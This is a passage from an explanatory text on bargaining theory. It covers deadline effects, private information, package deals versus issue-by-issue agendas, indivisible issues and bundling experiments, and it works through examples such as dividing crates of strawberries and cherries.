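If a player can choose when to make an offer, the best moment seems to be the last instant, when it becomes an ultimatum. In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, Ma and Manove (1993) added a random delay between sending an offer and its arrival. If the delay is equally likely to be anything up to ten minutes, an offer sent with two minutes left has only a 20% chance of arriving in time. But if an offer does arrive with two minutes left, the receiver can expect at most 20% of the pie by refusing, because her counter-offer also has only a 20% chance of arriving.

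In equilibrium, the players stay silent early on, then make and reject offers, and agree late, though they sometimes miss the deadline. Neither can be sure of making the last offer that arrives, so the expected split is close to even. This is much closer to what people do in laboratory experiments than the figures in the table above are, even though neither player in the model cares about fairness.

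#### Hidden limits

Private information can also produce a cluster of deals at the deadline. In the earlier screening example, 80% of buyers would pay $100 for an item and the other 20% would pay $60. The seller could not hold out for $100, because after a refusal she would want to lower the price. If no sale is possible after the second round, she cannot cut the price later, so in that round she can credibly ask for $100 as long as at least 60% of the remaining buyers would pay it.

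Knowing this, she asks for $100 in the first round too. Out of every 100 buyers, 50 pay it immediately, 30 pay it at the deadline, and the 20 who would pay only $60 never buy. Keen buyers gain nothing from buying at $100, so they don't mind which round they buy in. If more than 50 bought immediately, fewer than 60% of the rest would be keen. The seller would then drop the price to $60 in the last round, and the buyers who had paid $100 would regret not waiting.

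At a discount factor of 0.9, the seller expects $77 with the deadline, compared with $62 without it. The deadline lets her commit herself, which she couldn't do before, but it also prevents worthwhile sales to the $60 buyers.

*Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (2018) considers bargaining with a deadline in which only one player knows the size of the pie, the amount of money to be shared. If the other player always accepted half of the reported amount, the informed player would always report a small pie. No equilibrium both gives equal shares and avoids breakdown for every size of pie.

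#### Stubbornness, optimism and confusion

Some bargainers never move from their opening demand, and others can profit from being mistaken for them. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) shows that rational bargainers may copy the demands of obstinate ones and hold out as the deadline approaches, even though they aren't sure exactly when it will arrive, because conceding would reveal that they were pretending. Hurkens and Vulkan describe a related model by Chaim Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann, in which players cannot accept anything worse than an offer they have already refused. Refusing an offer therefore strengthens a player's position for the rest of the talks, and the players reach agreement only at the deadline.

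Muhamet Yildiz attributes late agreement to excessive optimism on both sides. If each player sees an 80% chance of making the last offer and the discount factor is 0.9, then one round before the end each expects waiting to be worth 72% of the pie, so no division can satisfy both. In Yildiz's model, this optimism leads to late agreement if the deadline is fixed but immediate agreement if it is random. In Fanning's model, by contrast, bargainers hold out when the deadline is uncertain, so knowing whether the parties face a fixed date could help distinguish the two explanations.

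In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), the player receiving the offers loses track of how close the deadline is. The proposer keeps offering the deal she prefers, and the receiver sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses in the hope of something better. In the final round, the proposer may switch to the receiver's preferred deal to secure an agreement, which reveals that time has run out. The receiver's confusion gives him bargaining power, because he can rationally refuse an offer he would have to accept if he knew it was the last.

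#### Too little time

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when bargainers have less time. In an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students bargained in pairs over how to divide a salary budget, exchanging proposals and messages on a screen. They did not have to take turns, and both got nothing from the bargaining if they failed to agree. Each student took a quiz before bargaining. Students read in the instructions that the better performer in each pair had previously received two-thirds of the budget, which allowed the better performer to appeal to precedent and the other to equality.

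| Time limit | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.5% |
| 90 seconds | 31.4% |
| 45 seconds | 38.1% |

Even the pairs with 45 seconds exchanged several offers, so slow communication, as in Ma and Manove's model, probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Both students also knew the size of the budget. Time pressure increased failures most when a pair's first proposals were far apart, which fits better with stubbornness about rival claims. The pairs that agreed reached similar terms under the different limits, except that even splits were less common under time pressure.

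However, more time does not always help. *Optimal Deadlines for Agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2010) studies negotiations in which costly delay makes the parties more willing to share information. Postponing the deadline helps if the parties have stopped making concessions for good, but only prolongs the wait if they will start again just before the deadline. When the initial conflict is moderate, it is best to give the parties some time, but not unlimited time.

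## Bundling several issues into one offer

Aruna and Mohan may have more to settle than the price of the house. If Mohan badly wants to move in by June and Aruna doesn't mind when she leaves, he could pay a little more for an early date, and both would be better off. Whether they find this exchange depends partly on how they organise the talks. In the same 2006 paper that solves the one-issue game with a deadline, Fatima and colleagues compare three ways of negotiating over several issues:

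- In the package deal, every offer covers all the issues, and the other party accepts or rejects it whole.
- In the simultaneous procedure, the parties negotiate all the issues at the same time but independently, so an offer on one issue can't be conditional on another.
- In the sequential procedure, they settle the issues one after another.

The last two can also take the issues in groups, with a small package deal for each group.

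In the basic version of the model, both players know everything about each other. Each issue is a separate pie of size 1 that they can divide in any proportion. All the pies have the same deadline, and each refusal shrinks a pie to a fraction d of its previous size. A deal reached by the deadline gives a player a utility of

k1·x1 + k2·x2 + … + km·xm

where m is the number of issues, x1 is the amount of the first pie that the player receives, and k1 is what the whole of that pie is worth to the player. Exchanges are worthwhile when the two players have different values for k. A utility function of this kind is additive, because the value of one issue doesn't depend on what happens with the others.

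### How the proposer chooses a package

Suppose the pies are a crate of strawberries and a crate of cherries, and half of the remaining fruit rots after every refusal. Player 1 values a full crate of strawberries at 1 and a full crate of cherries at 2. Player 2 values the full crate of strawberries at 2 and the full crate of cherries at 1. The players have two rounds, and player 1 makes the first offer.

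If player 2 refuses the first offer, she can claim everything left in round two, which is half a crate of each fruit and worth 1.5 to her. Player 1 must therefore offer her a package worth at least 1.5 in round one. Many packages meet that condition, and he wants the one that leaves him with the most value. In general, the proposer keeps as much value as he can while giving the other player at least what she could get by refusing and making her own best proposal one round later.

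To solve this problem, he divides each issue's value to him by its value to her, which gives the amount he loses for each unit she gains. This ratio is 0.5 for strawberries and 2 for cherries, so he gives away strawberries first and would start on the cherries only if a full crate of strawberries were not enough. He gives her three-quarters of the crate, which is worth 1.5 to her, and keeps the other quarter and all the cherries, together worth 2.25 to him.

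This is a greedy method, meaning that at each step the proposer makes the concession that loses him the least relative to what she gains, and never goes back. It finds the best package because a proposer who gave away cherries while he still had strawberries could swap some of one for the other, leave her equally well off and keep more for himself. Computer scientists use the same method for the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the goods worth the most per kilo and can cut the last item to fit. In longer negotiations, the players repeat the calculation for every round, from the last to the first.

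If the players negotiated over each crate separately, the one-issue solution would give each of them half of each crate, worth 1.5 in total to either player. They could each have had 2 if he had swapped his half-crate of strawberries for her half-crate of cherries. The package deal avoids this waste, but player 1 keeps the whole gain from bundling, so player 2 gets no more than in separate talks.

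### Who gets the gain

Player 2 does better if there are three rounds. In round three, player 1 could claim the remaining quarter-crate of each fruit, worth 0.75 to him. In round two, player 2 could win his agreement with 0.375 of a crate of cherries. She would keep half a crate of strawberries and 0.125 of a crate of cherries, worth 1.125 to her. Player 1 has to match that value in round one by giving her 0.5625 of a crate of strawberries, and he keeps fruit worth 2.4375 to him.

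The table compares the two players' utilities for different numbers of rounds.

| Rounds | Package deal (player 1, player 2) | Separate talks (player 1, player 2) | Gain from bundling (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | 2.4375, 1.125 | 2.25, 0.75 | 0.1875, 0.375 |
| 4 | 2.39, 1.22 | 1.88, 1.13 | 0.52, 0.09 |
| Very many | 2.4, 1.2 | 2, 1 | 0.4, 0.2 |

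The responder benefits from bundling only if she could make a favourable exchange in the next round. With two rounds, her next proposal would be the last, and she would take everything. With three rounds, her next proposal would include an exchange, so player 1 has to compensate her for giving up the chance to make it. With four rounds, her gain is smaller than with three, because player 1 could make a favourable exchange in round three, and she would have to offer him more in round two.

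Bundling only some of the issues captures part of the gain from bundling them all. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *On Efficient Procedures for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, give an example with three issues, two rounds and d = 0.5. The issues are worth 1, 2 and 3 to player 1, and 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to player 2. Player 1 gets 3 with no bundling and 3.75 if the players bundle only the first two issues. If they bundle all three, player 1 keeps an eighth of the first issue and all of the other two, and gets 5.125. Player 2 gets 0.875 in each case.

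### Is the package best for both sides?

Fatima and colleagues compare the procedures on several counts.

| | Package deal | Simultaneous procedure | Sequential procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the players agree | All issues in round 1 | All issues in round 1 | First issue or group in round 1, second in round 2, and so on |
| Always Pareto-optimal | Yes | No | No |
| Only one possible division of the issues | Yes, unless two issues have the same ratio of values | Yes, unless this happens within a group | Yes, unless this happens within a group |
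| Computing time grows with | Number of issues × number of rounds | Issues in the largest group × number of rounds | Issues in the largest group × number of rounds |

The package deal is Pareto-optimal because the proposer keeps as much as possible given what the other player receives, and because they agree before any fruit rots. If the ratio of player 1's value to player 2's is the same for two issues, the proposer doesn't care which he gives away first. For example, suppose the crate of strawberries is worth 1 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, and the crate of cherries is worth 2 to him and 4 to her. He can offer her all the strawberries and a quarter of the cherries, or three-quarters of the cherries and no strawberries. Either way he gets 1.5 and she gets 3, so the choice doesn't affect how well off they are.

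Because the groups together contain the same issues as the package, solving them all takes about as much computing time as solving the package, unless several computers handle the groups in parallel.

The paper's main theorem is that the package deal is at least as good for both players as any other way of grouping the issues. In the two-round example, player 2 gets 1.5 from either procedure. The published proof relies on packages allowing exchanges that separate talks rule out. That alone doesn't show that both players benefit, because a player who expects to gain from bundling in one round can demand more in the round before.

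Working backwards from the deadline fills this gap. In the last round, the proposer takes everything under either procedure, so bundling makes no difference. In any earlier round, the responder gets what she could obtain as the proposer one round later, so if bundling doesn't hurt her then, it doesn't hurt her now. With a package, the proposer can always give her the fruit she would take for herself in the next round and keep what she would have left him, plus whatever would have rotted. Separate talks also save him the fruit that would have rotted, but she would have left him at least as much with a package. So if neither player loses from bundling in one round, neither loses in the round before, and the argument carries back to round one.

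Separate talks are better for both players than sequential ones, because in sequential talks the later issues lose value while the players settle the earlier ones. If the players in the two-round example settled the strawberries first and then had two rounds for the cherries, half the cherries would rot before the cherry talks began. Player 1's total would fall from 1.5 to 1, and player 2's from 1.5 to 1.25.

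Besides additive utilities, the theorem assumes several things, including that the same player makes the first offer on every issue under every procedure. Suppose there are three rounds and, in separate talks, player 1 opens on the cherries and player 2 on the strawberries. Each keeps three-quarters of their favourite fruit and gets a quarter of the other, for a total utility of 1.75. Player 2 would not agree to bundle the issues if player 1 opened, because she would then get only 1.125. She might agree if a coin toss decided who opened, since each player would then get 1.78 on average.

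The comparison with the sequential procedure also requires each issue to have its own deadline, counted from the start of talks on that issue. If all issues share one fixed date, those discussed later have fewer rounds left, which may shift the advantage to the other player. With d = 0.9, three rounds and player 1 opening, player 2 gets 0.09 of a crate. If player 1 instead opens talks over that crate in round two, player 2 makes the last offer and gets 0.81 of the original crate, even though some of the fruit has rotted.

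Roman Inderst had already found that the package deal was best in a model with full information and no deadline, though that model had more than one equilibrium. Other economists have described conditions under which at least one party prefers to settle issues separately or in a particular order.

### When the other side's values are uncertain

To propose a good package, player 1 has to know what player 2 wants. Fatima and colleagues extend their model to players who know only the opponent's possible values and the probability of each. The proposer works out the best package for each possible opponent, then offers the one with the highest expected payoff, allowing for the chance that the real opponent refuses it.

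In their example, the strawberries are again worth 1 to player 1 and the cherries 2, with d = 0.5 and two rounds. There is a 10% chance that player 2 has the same values as he does, and a 90% chance that the strawberries are worth 5 to her and the cherries 1. If he offers all the strawberries and a quarter of the cherries, she accepts in either case and he keeps 1.5. If he offers 60% of the strawberries and no cherries, he keeps 2.4 if she accepts. She accepts if she prefers strawberries, but if she shares his values, she refuses and takes everything in round two. The second offer has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2.4, or 2.16, which is more than 1.5, so he makes that one.

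Ties now matter, because packages that are equally good for one kind of opponent can be very different for another. An opponent with player 1's tastes would be just as happy with three-quarters of the cherries as with the safe package, and player 1 would lose 1.5 either way. But a strawberry lover would refuse the cherries. The proposer therefore has to check every order in which he could give away the tied issues, which means 6 orders for three tied issues and more than 3.6 million for ten. Fatima and colleagues assume that few issues are tied. The computation for each round also grows with the cube of the number of possible opponents, so doubling that number takes about eight times as much computing.

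When the opponent refuses an offer, the proposer infers that the opponent is not the type he assumed and rules that type out. Each player makes an offer only every other round, so with r possible types, agreement can take until round 2r − 1, or until the deadline if that comes first. The package deal is still the procedure that gives both players the highest expected utility. Fatima and colleagues reach the same conclusion when only one player is uncertain, and in a companion paper they extend it to players who don't know each other's deadlines.

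Some of the other results are weaker under uncertainty than they sound. The package deal is efficient only when judged by the proposer's beliefs about the opponent, though Fatima and colleagues still call it Pareto-optimal. In the example above, there is a 10% chance that half the fruit rots before the players agree. Their uniqueness proof shows that their method of calculation produces a single offer in each round, but it doesn't rule out the other equilibria that private information usually allows.

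People may be able to find good packages without this kind of calculation. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, bargainers with private information had to agree on both a price and which issues to include. They often traded the efficient set of issues despite lacking information about individual ones. Being able to make deals over bundles was critical to reaching beneficial agreements. More information raised the rate of agreement when there was little to gain, but could lower it when there was a lot to gain, because people took more risks and disagreed about what was fair. Successful pairs tended to make offers halfway towards the other side's latest demand, as buyers and sellers do on eBay.

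### Issues whose values don't add up

The greedy method also relies on each issue having a fixed value per unit. Fatima and colleagues relax this slightly by letting a player's value for one issue depend on the amounts received of the others. For example, each unit of the first issue might add 1 to a player's utility directly but subtract 1 by making the second issue less satisfying, for a net effect of zero. A stronger side effect would make the net effect negative. Because all these effects are proportional to the amounts received, the effects of each issue add up to a single new weight, and the greedy method still works with the new weights.

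The published solution does not handle negative weights correctly. In the last round, it has the proposer take all of every pie, including any that makes the proposer worse off. The proposer would do better to leave that pie to an opponent who wants it. Because the solution is worked out backward from the last round, the earlier offers would also change.

This form of interdependence also leaves out the kind that matters most in many real negotiations, where the value of one choice depends on another. Ito, Hattori and Klein, in *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents*, point out that engineers negotiating over the design of a car can't add the value of a carburettor to the value of an engine, because a carburettor that works well with one engine may be useless with another. With fixed weights, the carburettor would have the same value whichever engine they chose.

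The proposer's problem can become much harder when utilities are non-linear. If a new engine and a new carburettor are improvements only when installed together, a program that changes one item at a time will reject both and never find the better design. Fatima and colleagues conclude that non-linear problems require approximation. An approximate package may miss some worthwhile exchanges, so it may not be Pareto-optimal. They still expect their results about the timing of agreement to hold, because those depend on what the players know, not on the shape of their utilities.

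A non-linear problem is still manageable if each further unit of an issue is worth less than the one before and the issues don't affect each other. Small improvements then always lead towards the best package, and standard optimisation methods can find it to any precision the players need. The serious difficulties come from combinations like the engine and the carburettor, which have value only together.

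### Issues that can't be divided

Two companies can split money in any proportion, but if they divide a list of jobs, each job may have to go entirely to one of them. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2007), in *Approximate and Online Multi-Issue Negotiation*, study packages of such indivisible issues. With only one issue, the player who makes the last offer gets it, however impatient that player is, because the other player cannot offer part of it in return for settling early.

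With several issues, a player can give up one to get another. In one example, the first issue is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, while the second is worth 1 to him and 5 to her. Player 1 makes the first offer, and there are two rounds with a discount factor of d = 0.5. If player 2 rejects his offer, she can claim both issues in round two, which would be worth 3 to her after discounting. He therefore offers her the second issue and keeps the first, so he gets 3 and she gets 5. If he could divide the second issue, he would give her only 60% of it, so he would get 3.4 and she would get 3.

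Indivisible issues can also make player 2 prefer separate talks. She would make the last offer on both issues, and in the one-issue solution player 1 concedes at once, so she would get both, for a utility of 6. (He gets nothing either way, so he could just as well delay until round two, leaving her with 3.) The theorem that a package is best for both players therefore doesn't automatically hold for indivisible issues.

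Finding the right package is also harder, because the greedy method can fail. Suppose one issue is worth 3 to player 1 and 6 to player 2, another is worth 6 to him and 10 to her, and he must give her at least 10. He loses less per unit of her gain on the first issue, so the greedy method gives it away first. She then has only 6, so he must give her the second issue too, which leaves him with nothing. He would do better to give her only the second issue and keep the first.

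With 40 indivisible issues, there are more than a trillion possible packages. Fatima and colleagues prove that finding the equilibrium offers is NP-hard, even when both players have full information, so no known method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The proof uses the 0–1 knapsack problem, in which each item must be packed whole or left out. Any such problem can arise in a two-round negotiation, since the discount factor determines how much the proposer must concede. Many cases are still easy. If the values are small whole numbers, for example, a computer can quickly find the best package by building a table of the possible totals.

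For harder cases, Fatima and colleagues use an existing approximation method for knapsack problems. The user chooses a maximum relative error ε, and the time to calculate the opening offer grows in proportion to the number of rounds times the number of issues, divided by ε². Halving ε therefore makes the calculation take about four times as long. An opponent might be able to exploit the approximation errors, so Fatima and colleagues also show that the resulting strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

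In another version of the problem, issues arrive one at a time. The players know how many issues to expect, but they learn the value of each only when they start to discuss it, and they can't reopen an agreement later. They therefore have to decide who gets an issue without knowing whether a better exchange will be available later. The proposed method sets a threshold in advance and compares it with the ratio of the players' values for each new issue. On average, the result falls short of the best possible one by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the number of issues. With four times as many issues, this limit on the shortfall only doubles, so the limit per issue falls by half.

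### When the parties have to work out what a deal is worth

In all of these models, the players know what each package is worth to them, and the difficulty is choosing one. Larson and Sandholm study delivery companies that bargain over pooling their routes and don't know these values at the start. Planning the best routes is a computationally hard problem, and the companies have only until a deadline to work on it.

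Each company can spend its computing time on its own routes, on the joint plan or on the other company's routes. Planning its own routes improves its fallback if the talks fail. Working on the joint plan increases the value of a deal. Studying the other company's routes helps it estimate the lowest offer that company would accept. Each company has estimates of how much more computing is likely to improve its solutions, but it can't see what the other is working on.

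Larson and Sandholm first assume that both companies can predict exactly how good each plan will be after any amount of computing. The responder, which will receive the final offer, then spends all its computing time on its own routes. The proposer compares what it could earn alone with the value of the joint plan minus the responder's fallback. Suppose that by the deadline the joint plan could be worth £100, the proposer's own plan £50 and the responder's £40. The proposer works only on the joint plan, offers £40 and keeps £60. The responder never uses its own routes, but without them it would have had to accept less.

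If the results of computing are uncertain, the proposer may also spend some time on the responder's problem to estimate what the responder will accept. The proposer can still offer too little, or find that the joint plan isn't good enough, so the companies may fail to agree. Each company would also have to keep updating its estimates of the other's progress. Larson and Sandholm note that these calculations may require too much computation for a company with limited computing time. They also find that the companies normally stay silent until the deadline, which reduces the computation because each company has to plan for only one offer.

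## Settling issues one at a time or in part

Many negotiators settle one issue and then move on to the next, even though the 2006 comparison of procedures concluded that package deals are best for both sides. *The Game of Negotiations* (Busch and Horstmann, 1999) collected reasons for this from practical guides to negotiation. Some practitioners advise starting with easy issues to build trust and momentum. Others prefer to start with the hard ones, because this looks tough and because settling the rest is pointless if talks on the hard ones fail.

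Practitioners also disagree about when each agreement should take effect. If none takes effect until every issue is settled, a dispute over a small issue can delay agreement on a large one. But a party that can still improve an earlier concession may be able to use it to resolve a later dispute. Software designers have another reason to avoid bundling issues. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2002) note in *Multi-Issue Negotiation Under Time Constraints* that bundling requires complex computations, whereas negotiating issues one at a time is simpler.

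### How the order changes who gains

In *The importance of the agenda in bargaining*, Fershtman (1990) studied players who take up issues in a fixed order, called the agenda, and carry out their agreements only after settling every issue. He found that the agenda can change the outcome. When the players disagree about which issues matter most, they may want different agendas, and the result can be wasteful.

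The two crates of fruit show how this can happen. Player 1 again values a full crate of strawberries at 1 and a full crate of cherries at 2, and player 2 values them the other way round. Half of all the fruit rots after each refusal, there is no deadline, and nobody may eat anything until the players have divided both crates. Player 1 makes the first offer. Once the players agree on one crate, the player whose offer was accepted makes the first offer on the other.

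Suppose the agenda puts cherries first. In equilibrium, player 1 asks for a third of the cherries and then for two-thirds of the strawberries, which leaves each player with fruit worth 1.33. If he asked for more cherries, player 2 would refuse. She would then offer him a third of the remaining cherries and claim all the remaining strawberries, and he would agree because he could get no more by letting the fruit rot further. Her share would be worth 2.67 fresh, but 1.33 after half the fruit had rotted, so she has no reason to accept less than 1.33 now.

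The table compares the two agendas with a package deal under the same conditions.

| Procedure | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Value (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherries first | 1/3 of cherries, 2/3 of strawberries | 2/3 of cherries, 1/3 of strawberries | 1.33, 1.33 |
| Strawberries first | All cherries, 2/3 of strawberries | 1/3 of strawberries | 2.67, 0.67 |
| Package deal | All cherries, 40% of strawberries | 60% of strawberries | 2.4, 1.2 |

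Each player wants to start with the fruit that the other prefers. A player who has already won some of their favourite fruit loses more if it rots during the remaining talks, so they have to concede more. Starting with cherries is also wasteful, because each player ends up with most of the fruit they like less.

The agenda's effect depends on who opens the later talks. If player 1 opened the talks on both crates regardless of what had happened before, he would get 2.5 and player 2 would get 1 under either agenda. The agenda would also make no difference if the players always reached Nash's solution. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* proves that Nash's solution is the only one that meets a short list of standard conditions and gives the same result whether the parties settle issues one at a time or all at once.

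### The case against compulsory bundling

In this example, player 2 would rather start with cherries than negotiate a package, and player 1 would rather start with strawberries. This does not contradict the 2006 theorem, which assumes that a deal on one issue has no effect on the talks about another. Here the players can't eat the fruit they have already divided until they agree on the rest, so each deal changes how much they lose from later delay.

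In *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?*, Lang and Rosenthal (2001) used Rubinstein-style models with full information to ask whether it is ever sensible to make an offer on only some of the issues. They concluded that it is in realistic settings, and that requiring all offers to cover every issue may harm one or both parties.

Requiring every offer to cover all the issues can hurt one party simply by taking away an agenda that favoured it. It can hurt both only if the package deal is delayed or not Pareto-optimal, because no other procedure can be better for both than an immediate, Pareto-optimal deal. For example, Aruna and Mohan might agree on the price of the house but argue for weeks over the furniture. If every offer had to cover both, the sale of the house would have to wait as well.

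Parties can also choose the agenda as they bargain. They do so in Roman Inderst's *Multi-issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda* (2000), where the package came out best. *Agenda Restrictions in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (2000), by In and Serrano, lets players raise any open issue but make offers on only one at a time. This game has many equilibria, some with delay. Because an offer on one issue cannot include compensation on another, a proposer has less scope to tempt the other player away from a wasteful plan.

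According to Flamini's *A Note on Agenda Restrictions in Multi-issue Bargaining*, the many equilibria disappear if some time passes between settling one issue and opening the next. Flamini's later paper, *Best Agendas in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (2007), showed that players then discuss the most important issue first. If a pause costs 10% of the value of the unsettled issues, postponing a £100 issue costs £10, while postponing a £20 issue costs only £2.

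Deadlines can determine the order too. In the 2002 model by Fatima and colleagues, the players settle each issue at the time that suits them best, given their deadlines and attitudes to delay. Putting each agreement into effect immediately is never worse for them than waiting until they have settled every issue, though the outcome is not always Pareto-optimal.

### An issue that has to wait

A package deal may be impossible because one issue is not ready to be settled. Acharya and Ortner (2012), in *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, give the example of an economics department with two openings, one of them for a political economist. The political economists have found a candidate but need the theorists' support to hire her. They could promise to support a theorist for the other post later, but that promise would not be binding. The theorists may therefore prefer to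 wait until their own candidate appears, so the department can make both offers together, even though the political economists' candidate may take a job elsewhere in the meantime.

In the model, one pie is available now and the other arrives at an unpredictable time. The players can't commit to a division of the later pie before it arrives. A coin toss decides who makes the offer in each round.

Suppose the cherries are ripe now and the strawberries are not. The players value them as before, and each round of delay reduces that value by 10%. Acharya and Ortner first require every agreement to cover a whole crate. If the players divide the cherries immediately, they will later split the strawberries roughly evenly, even though player 2 likes strawberries more. An even split of both crates would give each player fruit worth 1.5. If they wait and bargain over both crates together, each gets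 most of their favourite fruit, and the average value rises to 1.94.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the strawberries are likely to ripen soon. With these numbers, the players leave the cherries untouched if the strawberries have more than about a 17% chance of ripening in each round, or an average wait of less than six rounds. Both players know everything about each other, and they delay only because they can't make a binding agreement about the strawberries. If they could, they would settle both crates at the start.

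In the revised version of the paper, Acharya and Ortner (2013) focus on players who can divide part of a crate and save the rest. If the chance of ripening is above about 7%, the players divide 59% of the cherries immediately and save 41%, so that player 1 can later take the saved cherries in exchange for strawberries. Saving more than 41% brings a smaller benefit because player 2 would already get all the strawberries whenever she made the offer, so extra cherries would improve the exchange only when player 1 made it.

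Partial agreements therefore prevent a complete standstill but can prevent a complete agreement too. If the chance of ripening is 10%, players who can only settle whole crates settle the cherries immediately, while players who can divide a crate leave some cherries for later. The larger the later crate, the more cherries they leave. If it is at least 2.4 times as large, they leave all the cherries until it arrives. Acharya and Ortner compare these partial deals to laws that leave some questions for later and supply contracts that leave some terms unspecified.

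### Conceding on one issue to signal strength

In 1996, the economists Mehmet Bac and Horst Raff proposed that, with private information, a party may settle one issue first to show that it is in a strong position. Busch and Horstmann object that players in this model negotiate issue by issue only because it saves them costs, and that they could signal equally well with offers covering all the issues. Busch and Horstmann's own model excludes cases in which a strong party could prove its strength just by waiting.

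Suppose a buyer wants a table and a carpet, and the seller gets no value from keeping either. Both sides know that the table is worth $100 to the buyer. The carpet is worth either $140 or $80 to him, and only he knows which, though the seller is fairly sure it is $140. A buyer who values the carpet at $80 is in a stronger bargaining position because he loses less from delay. The discount factor is 0.9, the buyer makes the first offer, and each item changes hands as soon as they agree on its price.

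In equilibrium, a buyer who values the carpet at $140 offers $113.68 for the table and carpet together. A buyer who values the carpet at $80 offers $61.79 for the table alone, which is $14.42 more than he would offer if the table were the only item for sale. The seller accepts and concludes from his offer that the carpet is worth only $80 to him, so she sells it to him for $42.11 one round later.

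A $140 buyer gains $126.32 from his offer for both items. If he copied the $80 buyer, he would gain $38.21 on the table and $97.89 on the carpet. The carpet gain would come one round later, so it would be worth $88.11 now. His total would again be $126.32, so he has no reason to copy. The $80 buyer gains $72.32 from this plan, compared with $66.32 if he paid $113.68 for both.

The buyer has to start with the table. Once they had settled the price of the carpet, anything the seller learned about its value to the buyer would not affect the price of the table. This supports the advice to start with easy issues, if "easy" means that both sides know what is at stake. But if nothing changes hands until they have settled both prices, the seller's beliefs matter throughout, and the first issue only has to be large enough to contain the concession. When signalling would occur under either rule, all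 parties prefer agreements to take effect immediately.

Compulsory bundling can hurt or help the $80 buyer. If every offer had to cover both items, both kinds of buyer would make the same offer, which would be higher the more confident the seller was of facing a $140 buyer. If she thought the chance was 98%, they would offer $111.41 and the $80 buyer would gain $68.59, less than he gets by signalling. If she thought it was 90%, they would offer $102.32 and he would gain $77.68, which is more. He can't get that price when separate offers are allowed, because the seller would take an offer for both items as a sign that he was a $140 buyer.

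These results depend on restrictions on what the seller may infer from unexpected offers. Under these restrictions, the signalling equilibrium is the only one in this example if the seller thinks the chance of facing a $140 buyer is at least 82%. At somewhat lower probabilities there are several equilibria, and at low probabilities the buyer has no need to signal.

### Pricing every combination

When people bargain over a single item, private information prevents some worthwhile sales, as it does on eBay. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016) show in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* that parties can avoid such failures when they negotiate over many items, if they know the total gain available and can make offers on any combination of items.

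In one example, Alice owns four rugs. She values two at $0 and two at $8, while Bob values two at $2 and two at $10. Each of the four pairs of values occurs once, but neither knows which rugs the other values highly. Bob values three of the rugs more than Alice does, and trading those three would produce a total gain of $14.

If they negotiate separately over each rug, every equilibrium is inefficient. To be sure of selling both of her $0 rugs immediately, Alice could charge at most $2 for each. She would rather start with higher prices, sell the one that Bob values at $10, and sell the other later.

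Suppose instead that Alice prices every combination of rugs at $7 more than it is worth to her. The combination of both $0 rugs and one of the $8 rugs then costs $15. Alice makes the same profit on every combination, so Bob does best by choosing the one with the largest total gain. He pays $15 for three rugs that are worth $22 to him, and neither of them has to reveal the value of any single rug. If they make alternating offers, whoever makes the first offer asks for a little more than half of the $14 total gain, as in Rubinstein's game.

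Jackson and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is efficient under these conditions. Parties might know the total gain when there are many independent issues, because high and low values tend to average out. But even slight uncertainty about the total allows many equilibria, and the efficiency result then requires the further assumption that players occasionally make mistakes. A full price list also quickly becomes impractical, since four rugs can be combined in 15 ways and twenty in more than a million.

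*Beyond Dividing the Pie* reports an experiment that tested this theory. In the six main versions, 510 participants at the University of Valencia each bargained ten times, as buyers or sellers of up to three items. The buyer's value and the seller's cost for each item were random whole numbers from 0 to 33, so only about half the items were worth trading. Participants could make offers at any time. After the first minute, the talks had a 4% chance of breaking down every ten seconds.

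The versions differed in what participants knew besides their own values or costs, and in whether they could make offers on bundles. The table shows how often participants traded items with a gain of 8 or less, which private information should make hardest to sell.

| What participants also knew | Offers allowed | Small-gain items traded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both versions combined | 57% |
| The total gain | Single items only | 54% |
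| The total gain | Single items or bundles | 72% |
| The other side's values or costs | Both versions combined | 81% |

Knowing the total gain helped only when people could use bundles, as the theory predicts. The difference between 54% and 72% came entirely from negotiations in which more than one item was worth trading.

For items with a gain above 15, however, the agreement rate was 91% when participants knew only their own values or costs, 85% when they also knew the total and could bundle, and 79% when they knew everything. Participants realised between 75% and 82% of the available gains in all six versions, with no significant differences between versions. Bundling therefore enabled many small trades that would otherwise have failed, but it did not measurably raise the total value that participants obtained.

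People also used bundles less than the theory predicts. They usually began with offers on single items and turned to bundles later. Even when they knew the total gain and could bundle, only 32% of the items they traded were in bundles. After selling one item separately, they no longer knew how much gain remained, so they lost the information that makes bundling effective. They also asked for more when bundling, an average of 78% of the total gain in offers on all three items, compared with 52% in offers on one. Bundles therefore needed more rounds of offers, and in a version with a single take-it-or-leave-it stage, being able to bundle made no difference.

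The participants mostly took turns, although nobody told them to. In the median series of offers on an item or bundle, 75% of the offers after the opening one were direct replies to an offer from the other side. Series with more turn-taking were more likely to end in a sale.

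## Competitions between negotiating programs

Programs that negotiate for people take turns making offers because their designers adopted the alternating-offers protocol. Most designers did not use the model's equilibrium, because a program seldom has the information needed to calculate it. They instead wrote practical rules for making and accepting offers, and since 2010 they have entered the resulting programs in an annual tournament.

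### One option for every issue

Suppose two friends have their programs negotiate a trip to the cinema. An offer is a tuple, a list with one option for each issue, such as a comedy on Friday at the Odeon. With four films, three evenings and three cinemas, there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible offers. The programs must choose one of these, whereas Rubinstein's players can divide their pie in any proportion.

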